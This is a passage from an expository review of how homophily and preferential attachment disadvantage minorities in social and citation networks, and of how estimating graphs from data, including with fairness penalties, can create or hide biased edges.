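*Stronger together?* allows the two groups to differ in homophily and considers what happens when only the minority becomes more homophilic. In its model, any increase in a group's tendency to link internally reduces its tendency to link externally by the same amount, and the chance of a cross-group tie is the average of the two groups' external tendencies. If the 20 minority members raise their internal tendency by 0.1, each gains 1.9 ties inside the group and loses 4.0 outside it, while each majority member loses 1.0. The gap between the groups therefore widens by 1.1 ties per member. In a large population, an increase in minority homophily widens the gap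 if the minority is smaller than 25% and narrows it if the minority is larger, however homophilic the majority is.

Minority members can still lose ties when their group is above the 25% threshold. If they make up 30 of the 100 people, they lose 0.6 ties each, and the gap narrows only because majority members lose more (1.5 each). The paper says that the minority's average degree rises at this size, but its own formula contradicts this. Minority members gain ties only if they make up more than about a third of the population. The 25% figure also depends on the averaging. If the minority's tendency alone determined cross-group ties, the gap would start to narrow at about a third.

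### Growing networks

In the calculations so far, everyone is present from the start. Real networks grow, and newcomers often attach themselves to people who are already well connected, a pattern called preferential attachment. Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, combined it with homophily. Each newcomer in their model forms m links to existing nodes, and the chance of choosing node i is

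h_i × k_i / (the sum of h × k over all existing nodes),

where k_i is the degree of node i. The factor h_i equals h if the node belongs to the newcomer's group and 1 − h if it does not. At h = 0.5 groups play no part, at 1 people link only within their group, and at 0 only outside it. At h = 0.8, a newcomer is four times as likely to choose a member of their own group as an equally well-connected outsider.

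Take a minority of 20% that starts with 20% of all edge ends, and set h to 0.8. A majority newcomer's link goes to a minority member with probability (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or 6%. For a minority newcomer the figure is 50%. Four newcomers in five belong to the majority, so the minority receives only about 15% of the links that newcomers form. The newcomers' own ends of those links also count, and 20% of these belong to the minority, which brings its share of new ends to about 17%. That lower share makes minority members less attractive to the next newcomers, and so on until the share settles. Solving the paper's equation for a 20% minority gives these final shares:

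| Homophily h | Minority's share of edge ends |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 40.8% |
| 0.5 | 20.0% |
| 0.6 | 17.3% |
| 0.8 | 16.2% |
| 0.9 | 17.5% |
| 1 | 20.0% |

In the model with newcomers, moderate homophily is worse for the minority than complete segregation. When the groups separate entirely, minority members no longer compete with better-connected majority members for newcomers, and every minority newcomer still brings m links. But in the calculation with fixed probabilities, complete segregation would leave majority members with 7.9 friends and minority members with 1.9. The results differ because only the model with newcomers lets people make up for the contacts they lose outside their group.

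Equal degrees do not guarantee equal access to information, though. Karimi and colleagues simulated information spreading from a random person through a network of 2,000 people. Once h reached about 0.9, the information took far longer to cross between groups, and at h = 1 it never crossed.

The minority's loss is much larger among the best-connected nodes than its share of 16% instead of 20% suggests. In the model, a node's degree grows as a power of time, and at h = 0.8 the exponent is about 0.38 for the minority and 0.52 for the majority. If the network grows a hundredfold, the degree of an early minority node rises about sixfold and that of an early majority node about elevenfold. These exponents imply that the minority would make up roughly 10% of the top tenth of nodes by degree and 5% of the top hundredth. Any system that ranks people by their connections would reproduce this imbalance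 in the results it shows users, and Ferrara argues that algorithms built only for accuracy or efficiency can concentrate visibility further.

Karimi and colleagues compared the model with four real networks, estimating a separate homophily value for each group.

| Network | Minority | Homophily (minority, majority) | Minority among the top ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual contacts in Brazil | Sex workers, 40% | 0, 0 | Over-represented |
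| Online dating | The smaller of two groups, 44% | 0.20, 0.17 | Over-represented |
| Computer science collaborations | Women, 22% | 0.57, 0.56 | Slightly under-represented |
| Physics citations | Classical statistical mechanics, 37% | 0.8, 1.0 | Heavily under-represented |

Most of the observed ranks fell well within the spread of the simulated ones. The estimates come from the number of edges within each group, which together with the total number of edges already fixes each group's average degree. The real test is therefore whether the model reproduces the top ranks, which it largely does. But sex workers have many contacts because of their occupation, whatever rule newcomers follow, and the minority that fares worst is a branch of physics, which is not a sensitive attribute. In the one homophilous network with a sensitive attribute, women's share of the top ranks is close to their share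 of the population.

### The glass-ceiling theorem

In *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks*, Avin, Mathieu and colleagues (2015) proved a general result for a very similar model, whereas simulations cover only the cases someone has run. They describe the model in terms of doctoral students choosing mentors. Each new student belongs to the minority with probability r and picks a mentor with probability proportional to the mentor's degree. If both belong to the same group, the link forms. If they belong to different groups, the link forms with probability ρ, and otherwise the student picks again. A ρ of 1 means no homophily, and a ρ of 0 means full segregation. An h of 0.8 in the model of Karimi and colleagues corresponds to a ρ of 0.25.

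When most applicants are men, the rule disadvantages female professors, even though it treats both groups alike and every student finds a mentor. A male professor who loses some of the female applicants loses few potential students, while a female professor who loses the same fraction of male applicants loses a large part of hers. Because she has fewer students, she also attracts fewer later on.

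Avin and colleagues distinguish power inequality, in which the minority's average degree stays below the majority's, from a glass ceiling, which concerns the best-connected members. They define a glass ceiling in two ways. In the first, the ratio of minority to majority members above a degree threshold falls towards zero as the network and the threshold grow. The second compares the average squared degree in the two groups, which gives extra weight to the best-connected members, and the ceiling is strong if the minority-to-majority ratio tends to zero.

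The theorem states that power inequality and both kinds of glass ceiling arise whenever 0 < r < 1/2 and 0 < ρ < 1. Even slight homophily is enough, and the starting network makes no difference. The proof shows that the number of nodes with degree k falls off as a power of k in both groups, but faster in the minority. In a second theorem, the assumptions are removed one at a time. The glass ceiling disappears if the groups are equal in size, there is no homophily, or segregation is complete. If newcomers choose mentors without regard to degree, there is no strong glass ceiling.

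The ratio of minority to majority members above the threshold reaches zero only in an infinitely large network, and it can fall slowly. In a simulated network of a million nodes with r = 0.3 and ρ = 0.7, the fitted powers were 3.07 for the minority and 2.86 for the majority. With these powers, raising the threshold tenfold would cut the ratio by just under 40%.

The theorem of Avin and colleagues also depends on homophily applying as strongly to popular people as to everyone else. In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) generate test networks with a different rule, which adds a fixed bonus to the degree of nodes in the newcomer's own group. They prove that a larger bonus always raises the expected assortativity. With a bonus of 6, a same-group node with three links is three times as attractive as an outsider with three links, but a same-group node with 100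 links is only 6% more attractive than an outsider with 100 links. The theorem does not cover this rule because homophily has little effect on the best-connected nodes.

### Mentors in computer science

Avin and colleagues proved that their rule is sufficient to make a minority fall behind, even if its members are just as able and every student has a mentor. This does not show that the rule caused any particular gap. They also found that homophily is necessary for a minority to fall behind, but this holds only within their model. In a real profession, women could be scarce at the top because more of them leave. The paper acknowledges this alternative, known as the leaky pipeline, and calls its own mechanism only one of several possible ones.

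They also examined a network of 434,232 computer scientists, inferring links between students and mentors from publication records. Women made up 21% of the network but less than 15% of those with two or more links, and their average degree was 1.48, against 1.87 for men. There were 101,607 links between a man and a woman. Random linking would have produced about 128,000 if men and women had the same average degree, but only about 110,800 given their actual degrees. Homophily reduced the number of mixed links by about 8% relative to the second baseline.

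That is probably too little to explain the whole gap. If ρ is set to reproduce the 8% shortfall, the model's equations give women 88% as many links as men, but in the data they have 79%. Women's share also falls most between people with one link and people with two, roughly the step from student to mentor, which is where a leaky pipeline would show. The model predicts a power above 3 for the minority, while the fitted value for women was 2.91. The data have the features the theorem requires and a gap in the predicted direction, but they fit the model only loosely.

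### Citations and unequal preferences

A citation, unlike a friendship, gives recognition in only one direction. *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations* (Nettasinghe, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a model of directed links. An earlier version of the model appeared in *A Directed, Bi-Populated Preferential Attachment Model* (2021). Each group has its own preference, which is the probability that an author cites someone they come across from their own group. The probability of citing someone they come across from the other group is one minus that preference.

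Nettasinghe and colleagues measure inequality by dividing the citations each group receives by the citations it gives, then dividing the women's figure by the men's. In a sample of 210 management researchers, women received 273 citations and gave 412, while men received 1,101 and gave 962. The ratio is (273/412) / (1,101/962) = 0.58, where 1 would mean equality. They proved that, if preferential attachment is not too strong, the ratio settles with probability 1 at a single value, however the network began. They then fitted the model to six fields.

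| Field | Women among authors | Men's preference for men | Women's preference for women | Observed ratio | Model ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 34% | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Economics | 28% | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Management | 35% | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Physics | 16% | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Computer science | 26% | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
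| Psychology | 50% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

In the model of Avin and colleagues, both groups are equally homophilous, so the glass ceiling disappears when they are the same size. If their preferences differ, a gap can persist even between groups of equal size. A minority can also have the advantage. Authors at the world's 100 top-ranked universities are a minority in every field, yet they receive far more recognition relative to what they give, and the advantage is larger for authors at the top 10. In the fitted model, elite authors strongly prefer to cite one another, and other authors also prefer to cite them.

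Whether a minority benefits from being more homophilous can also depend on the direction of links and how people replace lost ties. Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, simulated directed networks and ranked nodes by PageRank, which scores a node highly if other high-scoring nodes link to it. When both groups were homophilous, the minority got a fair share of the high ranks only if it was more homophilous than the majority. *Stronger together?* implies that becoming more homophilous hurts a small minority, because in its model the members lose more ties outside the group than they gain inside it.

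### Activity, tenure and resources

All these models assume that members of different groups behave alike except in whom they link to. Real groups also differ in how active they are, how long they have been present and what resources they have, and any of these differences could produce a gap in degree without homophily. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume equal activity. They show that the minority's rank improves if its members form more links when they join the network, which implies that a less active group would lose rank for reasons unrelated to homophily.

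Such differences are large in physics. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (Kong, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi, 2021) analysed 541,448 articles published by the American Physical Society between 1893 and 2010. Women entered the field later than men, published less at every career stage and left more often. After their first year, 38% of women stopped publishing, compared with 28% of men. Papers with a woman as first author were also scarce among the most cited.

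To compare similar papers, Kong and colleagues paired papers by men and women whose reference lists overlapped more than chance would explain. In five of ten subfields, the paired papers differed significantly in citations. The differences were no longer significant when they kept only pairs published within three years of each other. An older paper has had more time to collect citations, and its early citations attract more. The result supports preferential attachment and casts doubt on the idea that physicists pass over women's papers.

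This result is hard to reconcile with the fitted preferences for physics in the table above, which come from the same publisher's records. A man with a preference of 0.62 would be about 1.6 times as likely to cite a paper he came across if its author was a man rather than a woman. Since 84% of authors are men, papers by men should then receive clearly more citations than similar papers of the same age by women. Finding no significant difference does not prove that the citations are equal, especially because the date restriction reduced the number of pairs. Still, the more likely explanation is that the fitted "preference" includes differences in timing, output and topic that the model leaves out.

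Eminente and colleagues note that the preference parameters in their model summarise everything that makes ties within a group more or less likely than chance. They fitted the model to friendships in 139 school classes in England, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. In every class, a model with both migration background and sex fitted the friendships better than one with migration background alone. The simpler model overestimated the preference for friends of the same background, and the error grew with the correlation between background and sex. Both models can reproduce the segregation by background, so a good fit to that segregation does not show which preference caused it.

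The same doubt applies to elite universities. Their authors may attract citations because they have larger laboratories or more time for research, or because their work is better, and the fitted model would count all of this as other authors' preference for citing the elite. Nettasinghe and colleagues also estimated the preferences from the same citations that the model reproduces, so part of the agreement between model and data comes from the fitting. Separating homophily from resources would require data on funding and working conditions, which none of these models includes.

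## Estimating a graph from data: theory and simulation

The models above start from a rule for forming links and work out what graph results. Estimating a graph from data about its nodes is the reverse problem. *Topology Identification and Inference over Graphs* (Mateos, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is hopeless unless the analyst assumes some relation between the data and the unknown graph. Methods differ mainly in the relation they assume, so two analysts can draw different edges from the same data. A bias in those edges can come from real ties, from the data or from the assumption.

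### Correlation networks

The simplest assumption is that linked nodes behave alike. The analyst calculates the correlation between every pair of nodes over many observations and draws an edge wherever its absolute value exceeds a cut-off. Some analysts choose the cut-off to get a convenient number of edges, while others test whether each correlation differs from zero. Testing every pair produces many false edges in large graphs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. A hundred nodes with no ties form 4,950 pairs, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would draw about 250 edges among them. Standard corrections limit the expected share of false edges, but Mateos and colleagues warn that this guarantee assumes independent tests, which is rarely realistic for a graph.

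Chance errors of this kind need not favour any group. Real correlations between people who have no tie are a greater threat to fairness. Suppose again that there are ten people, six in A and four in B, but that none of them have ever met. A researcher records each person's weekly spending, which is the sum of a shock shared by their whole group and personal noise of equal variance. Spending then has a correlation of 0.5 between members of the same group, who share half their variance, and 0 between members of different groups, who share none.

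With a cut-off of 0.3, the estimated graph has all 21 possible edges within groups and none of the 24 possible edges between them, although the true graph is empty. Its assortativity coefficient is 1 and its group-wise gap is 2, the highest values possible for an unweighted graph. Just 100 weeks of records would be enough to produce nearly the same graph, since sampling error would remove only about 1% of the within-group edges and add edges to about 0.2% of the between-group pairs.

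Such a shock might be a pay cut at a firm that employs mostly members of A, or a flood in a neighbourhood where most residents are members of B. Segregated jobs and housing make shocks like these more likely. The estimated graph then reflects a real division between the groups, but it is wrong about who knows whom.

Unequal data quality can produce a different bias. Suppose that every pair among the ten people has a correlation of 0.5, but random errors in the records for B double the variance of that group's data. The measured correlation is still 0.5 within A, but it falls to about 0.35 between the groups and to 0.25 within B. The same cut-off now links every pair except those within B. An analyst might conclude that members of B avoid one another, when the groups differ only in the quality of their records.

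### Gaussian graphical models

Mateos and colleagues give the example of two genes whose activity rises and falls together because a third gene regulates both. The partial correlation between two nodes is the correlation that remains after accounting for all the other nodes. Using it removes the false edge between the two genes, as long as the third gene is in the data. If the data follow a joint Gaussian (normal) distribution, a partial correlation of zero means that the two nodes are independent once the values of all the others are known. A Gaussian graphical model is a graph with an edge between every two nodes whose partial correlation is not zero.

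These edges correspond to entries in the inverse of the covariance matrix, the table that records how much each pair of nodes varies together. If θ_ij is the entry of this inverse for nodes i and j, then

partial correlation of i and j = −θ_ij / √(θ_ii × θ_jj),

so every zero in the inverse is a missing edge. When there are fewer observations than nodes, however, the covariance matrix calculated from the data has no inverse. The usual solution is the graphical lasso, which looks for the matrix Θ that maximises

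log det Θ − trace(ĈΘ) − λ × (the sum of the absolute entries of Θ),

where Ĉ is the covariance matrix calculated from the data. The first two terms measure how well Θ explains the observations. The third puts a price on edges, so a larger λ gives a sparser graph.

Partial correlations weaken the false ties in the shared-shock example but do not remove them, because the shock is not one of the nodes. Within a group of n people, the partial correlation is exactly 1/n, which is 0.17 in A and 0.25 in B. Between the groups it is still 0. A cut-off of 0.2 would therefore link every pair in B and no pair in A. The smaller group looks like a clique only because it has fewer members. Each additional member provides another measurement of the shock, so controlling for the other members removes more of its effect.

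Related methods estimate a graph on which the data are smooth, meaning that linked nodes have similar values. Each edge adds a penalty equal to its weight times the squared difference between the values at its two ends. The review *From topology learning to graph generation* (Dong, Wai and colleagues, 2026) describes smoothness as one of the most natural assumptions about such data. It is also an assumption of homophily, since the method favors edges between similar nodes. In the shared-shock example, the expected squared difference between members of different groups is twice that between members of the same group, so an edge across groups has twice the expected penalty of an edge of the same weight within a group, even though neither kind of edge exists.

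### Graph-stationary signals

Navarro and co-authors build their main methods on a more general model, which *Network Topology Inference from Spectral Templates* (Segarra, Marques and colleagues, 2016) introduced for estimating graphs. In this model, every node starts with random noise, which spreads along the edges for some number of steps. The analyst sees only the result and does not know how much noise passes on at each step. Data that could have arisen this way are called graph-stationary.

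Suppose P knows Q and Q knows R, but P and R do not know each other. Each person's value is their own noise plus half the noise of each person they know. The three pairs then have the following correlations.

| Pair | True edge | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Yes | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Q and R | Yes | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| P and R | No | 0.20 | −0.71 |

P and R are correlated because both receive noise from Q. Accounting for Q makes them negatively correlated, because Q's value contains noise from both. If Q's value is known and P's noise was high, R's was probably low. A Gaussian graphical model would therefore add a strong negative edge between P and R, two people who have no tie.

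The stationarity method finds the correct edges in this example. If noise spreads along the edges, the covariance matrix C is a sum of powers of the adjacency matrix A, so the two matrices commute. This means that CA equals AC, although the order of multiplication normally matters for matrices. Equivalently, they have the same eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches without turning. For P, Q and R, the only matrices that commute with C and have zeros on the diagonal are multiples of the true adjacency matrix, so C determines the edges.

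Larger problems usually have many solutions. Segarra and colleagues note that the covariance matrix commutes with itself and with its own inverse, so either could serve as the graph. They choose the sparsest candidate, the one with the fewest edges. Finding it is computationally hard, so they minimise the total edge weight instead and prove conditions under which both methods give the same graph. Sparse graphs are easier to interpret, but a real social network may have more edges than the sparsest graph that fits the data.

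The shared shock misleads this method too. With six people in A and four in B, and no negative weights, no graph with an edge between the groups commutes with the covariance matrix. If everyone must also have at least one edge, the sparsest solutions split A into three pairs and B into two. There are 45 such graphs, all completely segregated, and the data give no reason to prefer one over another.

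### Limiting bias during estimation

Navarro and colleagues set out in 2024 to estimate graphs that fit the data but have less edge bias. Their method looks for the adjacency matrix A that minimises

total edge weight + β × bias,

provided that A and the covariance matrix commute to within a tolerance ε. The tolerance is necessary because a covariance matrix calculated from a limited number of observations contains errors. A larger β puts more emphasis on fairness. Unlike methods that alter a graph already known, this one balances the edges while it is inferring them.

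The bias term can be the group-wise gap, which compares the average edge within each group with the average edge between groups, or a stricter node-wise gap. In a graph with two groups, A and B, each person contributes twice the absolute difference between the share of A and the share of B that they are linked to, and the node-wise gap is the sum of these contributions. For example, a member of A who is linked to three of the six members of A and one of the four members of B contributes 2 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.50.

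The two gaps can differ. If half of each group link only to their own group and the other half link only to the other group, the group averages may balance even though nobody has a balanced set of friends. The node-wise gap detects this, but it has a small flaw because it counts each person as one of their own potential friends. If all ten people were friends with one another, the node-wise gap would be 4 instead of 0.

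In 2025, Navarro and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed limit, τ², on squared and averaged versions of these gaps. They also proposed a variant that limits bias through the graph's eigenvalues. This variant can fit the data more flexibly, but its graph may exceed the limit. *Fair GLASSO* (Navarro, Rey and colleagues, 2024) instead added a bias penalty to the graphical lasso. Edges in a Gaussian graphical model can be negative, so the penalty depends on both how densely groups are linked and whether their members tend to vary together or in opposite directions.

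### When fairness costs accuracy

The main theorem of the 2025 paper concerns the true graph's squared group-wise bias, R. If R is no greater than the limit τ², the true graph satisfies the limit, and Navarro and colleagues can guarantee the same maximum error as for estimation without a limit. If R is greater than τ², the error must be at least

½ × (size of the smallest group) × √(number of groups) × (√R − τ).

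Accuracy therefore has to fall only when the true graph's bias exceeds the limit. The paper proves a similar result for the node-wise gap, with a larger minimum error.

The formula's minimum error can be far too low. For the ten people with 16 friendships, R is 0.15, and if the limit is zero, the formula gives a minimum error of about 1.1. The error is the sum of the differences between the entries of the two adjacency matrices, where each edge appears twice, so 1.1 is equivalent to about half a friendship. But the smallest change that balances this graph completely is to remove 6.5 of the nine edges within A and two of the three within B, counting a weakened edge as a fraction, which gives an error of 17.

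A more serious weakness is that the guaranteed maximum error is too large to be informative. It divides the tolerance ε by the smallest mismatch with the data, per unit of weight, that any set of edges could have. The true graph nearly commutes with the covariance matrix, so this smallest mismatch must be tiny. As a result, when the true graph satisfies the limit, the guaranteed maximum is at least six times the graph's total weight. But the error can't exceed twice that weight, because the method never chooses a graph heavier than the true one if the true one is available. The theorem therefore shows only that a limit the true graph satisfies does not rule that graph out, and simulation has to test how well the method then performs.

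*Fair GLASSO* has a similar theorem for the graphical lasso, which bounds the error by the sum of two terms. The first term shrinks as observations accumulate. The second depends on the bias of the true graph and does not shrink with more data, but it disappears if that graph is unbiased or the penalty is weak enough. Navarro and colleagues assume groups of equal size in the proof, but they expect similar results whenever no group becomes vanishingly small.

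Both theorems assume that the data come from the graph the analyst is trying to estimate, so they do not cover the case that motivates much of this work, where the graph is fair but the data are not. They also depend on the bias of the true graph, which the analyst does not know.

### Simulations with a known graph

In the 2024 paper, Navarro and colleagues tested their method on simulated graphs of 30 nodes, each with two densely connected communities. In one version, each community was a group, which made the graph biased. In the other, they assigned nodes to groups at random. The table gives averages over 100 graphs. Bias is the group-wise gap divided by edge density.

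| Graph | Bias, groups match communities | Error | Bias, random groups | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 1.214 | – | 0.216 | – |
| Ordinary estimate | 0.962 | 0.040 | 0.197 | 0.040 |
| Group-wise penalty, β = 100 | 0.874 | 0.055 | 0.192 | 0.042 |
| Group-wise penalty, β = 1,000 | 0.705 | 0.091 | 0.164 | 0.063 |
| Node-wise penalty, β = 100 | 0.886 | 0.053 | 0.194 | 0.050 |
| Node-wise penalty, β = 1,000 | 0.725 | 0.108 | 0.177 | 0.129 |

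The stronger group-wise penalty more than doubled the error when the groups matched the communities and raised it by 58% when the groups were random. The penalty raised the error less when the true graph was fairer, as the later theorem would suggest. The error still rose with random groups because random assignment leaves some bias in a graph of 30 nodes, and the penalty removes that bias too. The stronger node-wise penalty more than tripled the error with random groups. People in a small graph have few ties, so their personal networks are often lopsided by chance, and balancing each one requires many changes.

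The ordinary estimate was 21% less biased than the true graph in one version and 9% less biased in the other. The estimates kept most of the true graph's bias and added none, which does not fit well with the concern that estimation makes bias worse.

The figures are probably lower because estimation errors are often unrelated to group membership and so reduce the contrast between groups. Two other experiments fit this explanation. Navarro and colleagues generated data on the friendship network of a 34-member karate club, a classic example of a network divided into factions, and raised the number of observations from 100 to 100,000. In the 2025 paper, they used random graphs with groups of unequal size and up to a million observations. In both cases, the estimates became more accurate and more biased as data accumulated, so more data does not remove edge bias that is present in the true graph.

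In the 2025 paper, Navarro and colleagues also varied the bias of the true graph by raising the share of edges between two groups from 20% to 80%, using 40 nodes and 100,000 observations. Limiting bias reduced accuracy near both extremes, because a graph in which people mostly link to the other group is also biased. When half the edges crossed between groups, the methods with a group-wise limit on bias were about as accurate as the ordinary method. In a second test, some members of each group linked mostly to their own group and others mostly to the other one. The group-wise methods lost little accuracy but left individual members' links unbalanced. Only the node-wise methods reduced that imbalance, but they lost more accuracy.

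### Senate votes

Navarro and colleagues also estimated a graph from 657 votes in the US Senate between 2013 and 2015. Its 51 nodes are the 50 states and the President. A senator's vote counts as 1 for yea, −1 for nay and 0 for anything else, and a state's value is the sum for its two senators. The groups are Democratic, Republican and mixed. Without a penalty, most of the estimated edges joined states of the same party. Adding the penalty produced more edges between parties, and the graph still nearly commuted with the covariance matrix. At the same level of bias, the group-wise penalty fitted the data better than the node-wise one.

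The true graph is unknown here, so the paper measures error by how far the estimate is from commuting. This tests the model's own assumption, which many different graphs can satisfy. The result shows that the votes do not rule out a more balanced graph, but not that such a graph is correct. The coding also discards information, because a state gets a 0 both when its senators vote on opposite sides and when both are absent. This mostly affects the mixed group.

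The paper suggests that the added edges could help identify potential collaborators across party lines. This use is reasonable because the penalty picks cross-party pairs that fit the votes relatively well. But the balanced graph would be misleading as a description of the Senate. Party-line voting is one of the main facts about the institution, and an analyst of voting should not try to ignore party.

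### Can estimation create bias?

In the 2025 paper, Navarro and colleagues tested their claim that unfair data can bias the estimate of a fair graph. They generated a random graph of 100 nodes with no group preference, then strengthened the edges within groups, weakened those between groups and drew a million observations from the altered graph. As the alteration grew, the ordinary estimate moved further from the original graph and became more biased. The methods with a limit on bias also became less accurate but stayed fairer. A cruder method, which estimates the graph and then rescales the weights to balance them, could also reduce bias but lost more accuracy.

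*Fair GLASSO* contains a similar experiment, in which the penalty improved both fairness and accuracy as the data became more biased. In both papers, the fair methods do well because the true graph is fair, as the penalty assumes. The 2025 experiment gives the authors' claim only limited support. Its observations come from the altered graph, so an ordinary estimate that becomes more biased is recovering the graph that produced them and inherits its bias from the data. The shared-shock example supports the claim more directly because its data don't come from a graph.

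The best evidence of amplification comes from the real networks in *Fair GLASSO*. Three of them have a known graph, so the bias of the estimated graph can be compared with that of the known one. Two are networks of pupils at a high school in Marseille, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The third is a network of researchers, grouped by the type of conference where they publish most. The figures in brackets are errors.

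| Network | True bias | Ordinary graphical lasso | Weak fairness penalty | Strong fairness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School, 126 pupils | 0.203 | 0.311 (0.266) | 0.482 (0.142) | 0.031 (0.145) |
| Friendship, 311 pupils | 0.149 | 0.407 (0.648) | 0.166 (0.051) | 0.015 (0.052) |
| Co-authorship, 130 researchers | 14.05 | 12.61 (0.200) | 10.33 (0.190) | 0.19 (0.243) |

The ordinary graphical lasso multiplied gender bias by about 1.5 in the first school network and by 2.7 in the second, but slightly reduced the bias in the co-authorship network. For the schools, Navarro and colleagues built both the true graph and the node data from the same records of contacts, sorted into sets of four. The increase must therefore have come from preparing the node data or from the estimation, rather than from biased records from another source.

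The second school network is weaker evidence than the large drop in error suggests, because the ordinary estimate was so inaccurate. Its error was 0.648, against about 0.05 for both versions with a fairness penalty. Making the penalty a million times stronger barely changed the 0.05, so fairness is unlikely to be the reason for the improvement. The ordinary estimate also came from a different algorithm, which may have suited these data badly. A better comparison would use the same algorithm as the fair versions with the penalty switched off, but the results for the real networks don't include one.

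In the first school network, the weak penalty gave a more accurate graph than the ordinary method but also a more biased one, with 2.4 times the bias of the true graph. Even a fairly good estimate can therefore amplify bias. The paper describes the bias under the weak penalty as similar to that of the true graph, but in this network the two were not close.

Navarro and colleagues argue that the data on co-authorship and on a fourth network, of films, which has no known true graph, must be biased because strong penalties improve the estimates. Their results do not support this. Strengthening the penalty raised the co-authorship error from 0.190 to 0.243. It lowered the film error slightly, from 0.0253 to 0.0248, but the ordinary method's error was lower still, at 0.0223.

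### A test with share prices

In the 2025 paper, Navarro and colleagues used the bias of an estimated graph as a signal for investors. The nodes are companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The data are daily changes in their share prices, and the groups are sectors. Share prices usually move together within a sector. If the group-wise bias falls, they are moving together across sectors, which makes it harder to spread risk, so the strategy is to invest only when the bias is above a threshold.

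The first test covered 71 companies in three sectors between February and May 2020, when the pandemic caused share prices to crash. The method with a group-wise limit earned the most. The second test used 112 companies and 170 weekly graphs from January 2019 onwards. The method with a node-wise limit came first, closely followed by the group-wise version and the ordinary method.

These results are a poor guide to future returns. Each method's threshold was the one that gave the highest final value, which an investor could not have known in advance, and both tests include the same crash. The results also have little to do with fairness, because sectors are not sensitive attributes and nobody is worse off when energy companies resemble one another. The strategy works only if the estimated bias rises and falls with real differences between sectors, so a graph forced into perfect balance would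 give the investor no signal.

### Does a balanced estimate still describe the world?

The answer depends on knowledge that the data may not contain. In the shared-shock example, the ten people are strangers, but their data would have the same covariance matrix if everyone were linked to all the other members of their own group, A or B, and noise spread along those edges in suitable amounts. If the data are Gaussian, no number of observations can distinguish the two situations. An analyst who adds a fairness penalty is choosing between such explanations on grounds other than the data.

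If the analyst has good grounds to believe that people form ties regardless of group but that the records exaggerate similarities within groups, a balanced estimate is probably closer to the truth. If that belief is wrong, the penalty can add false ties to the graph. An employment agency that relied on such a graph might tell only members of A about a vacancy and expect the news to reach B through friendships that exist only in the estimate. The balanced graph would then leave members of B worse off than an accurate but biased one.

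A balanced average can also hide implausible edges. In the karate club, the group-wise penalty in *Fair GLASSO* weakened strong ties within factions and produced more negative edges between members of the same faction. Positive and negative edges cancel when the gap compares averages, so the graph scores as fairer. But the negative edges imply that some members' values tend to move in the opposite direction from those of others in their faction, and the original friendships don't support this.

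When the analyst knows the source of the bias, modelling that source is usually better than balancing the result. Dong and colleagues describe methods that separate the part of the data explained by the graph from the part explained by other measured variables. If the researcher in the spending example had a separate record of the shocks, subtracting them would leave only personal noise, and the ten people would correctly appear as strangers. Subtracting each group's average spending instead would create correlations of −0.20 within A and −0.33 within B, so a cut-off of 0.3 in absolute value would wrongly link every pair in B.

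A balanced graph can still be a useful input to a decision if the aim is to treat groups alike rather than to describe their ties. However, *FairProp* (2026), a paper on fairness in machine learning with graphs, notes that enforcing a fairness constraint has a drawback when the sensitive attribute is correlated with what the model has to predict, and that a small measured disparity does not make a system equitable. An analyst who keeps the ordinary estimate alongside the balanced one can at least see which edges the penalty added or removed.

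With known ties, an analyst could run a stronger check by measuring whether a method adds false edges or misses true ones more often for some pairs of groups than for others. Navarro and colleagues set such measures aside because the true edges are usually unknown and a small subset of known edges is unlikely to represent every pair of groups well. A survey could solve the second problem by sampling the same number of pairs within A, within B and between the groups, and asking the people in each pair whether they know each other. Among the ten strangers, even a handful of such interviews would show that the 21 estimated ties were false.

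## Controlled experiments with graph neural networks

An organisation can use a recorded or estimated graph to make predictions about the people in it. A bank might use a customer's own records and those of linked customers to predict whether the customer will repay a loan. The usual tool is a graph neural network. To find out whether edges make its predictions less fair, researchers train two models on the same people. One is a graph neural network, which uses the graph and each person's features, such as age and spending. The other is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only the features.

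### Message passing

A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each node, called a representation, which at the start contains the node's features. Message passing updates the representations in rounds. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, write each round as two steps:

new representation of v = COMBINE(old representation of v, AGGREGATE(old representations of v's neighbours)).

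AGGREGATE is often some kind of average. After one round, a node's representation reflects its neighbours, and after two rounds it also reflects its neighbours' neighbours. A final step turns the representation into a prediction. The graph convolutional network (GCN), the standard model in these experiments, weights each neighbour by how many edges each of the two nodes has. A graph attention network (GAT) learns the weights from the data.

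If people befriend others in the same line of work, their friends' profiles help predict their occupation, so averaging those profiles improves accuracy. But the average also reflects anything else friends have in common, including sensitive attributes.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Group membership can still influence a graph neural network's predictions after race or gender is deleted from the features. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) explains that aggregation can repeatedly reinforce correlations between the sensitive attribute and the edges.

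Suppose one of the remaining features is a proxy for group membership. It averages +1 in group A and −1 in group B, with noise of standard deviation 2. Someone who guessed A for every positive value and B for every negative one would be right 69% of the time.

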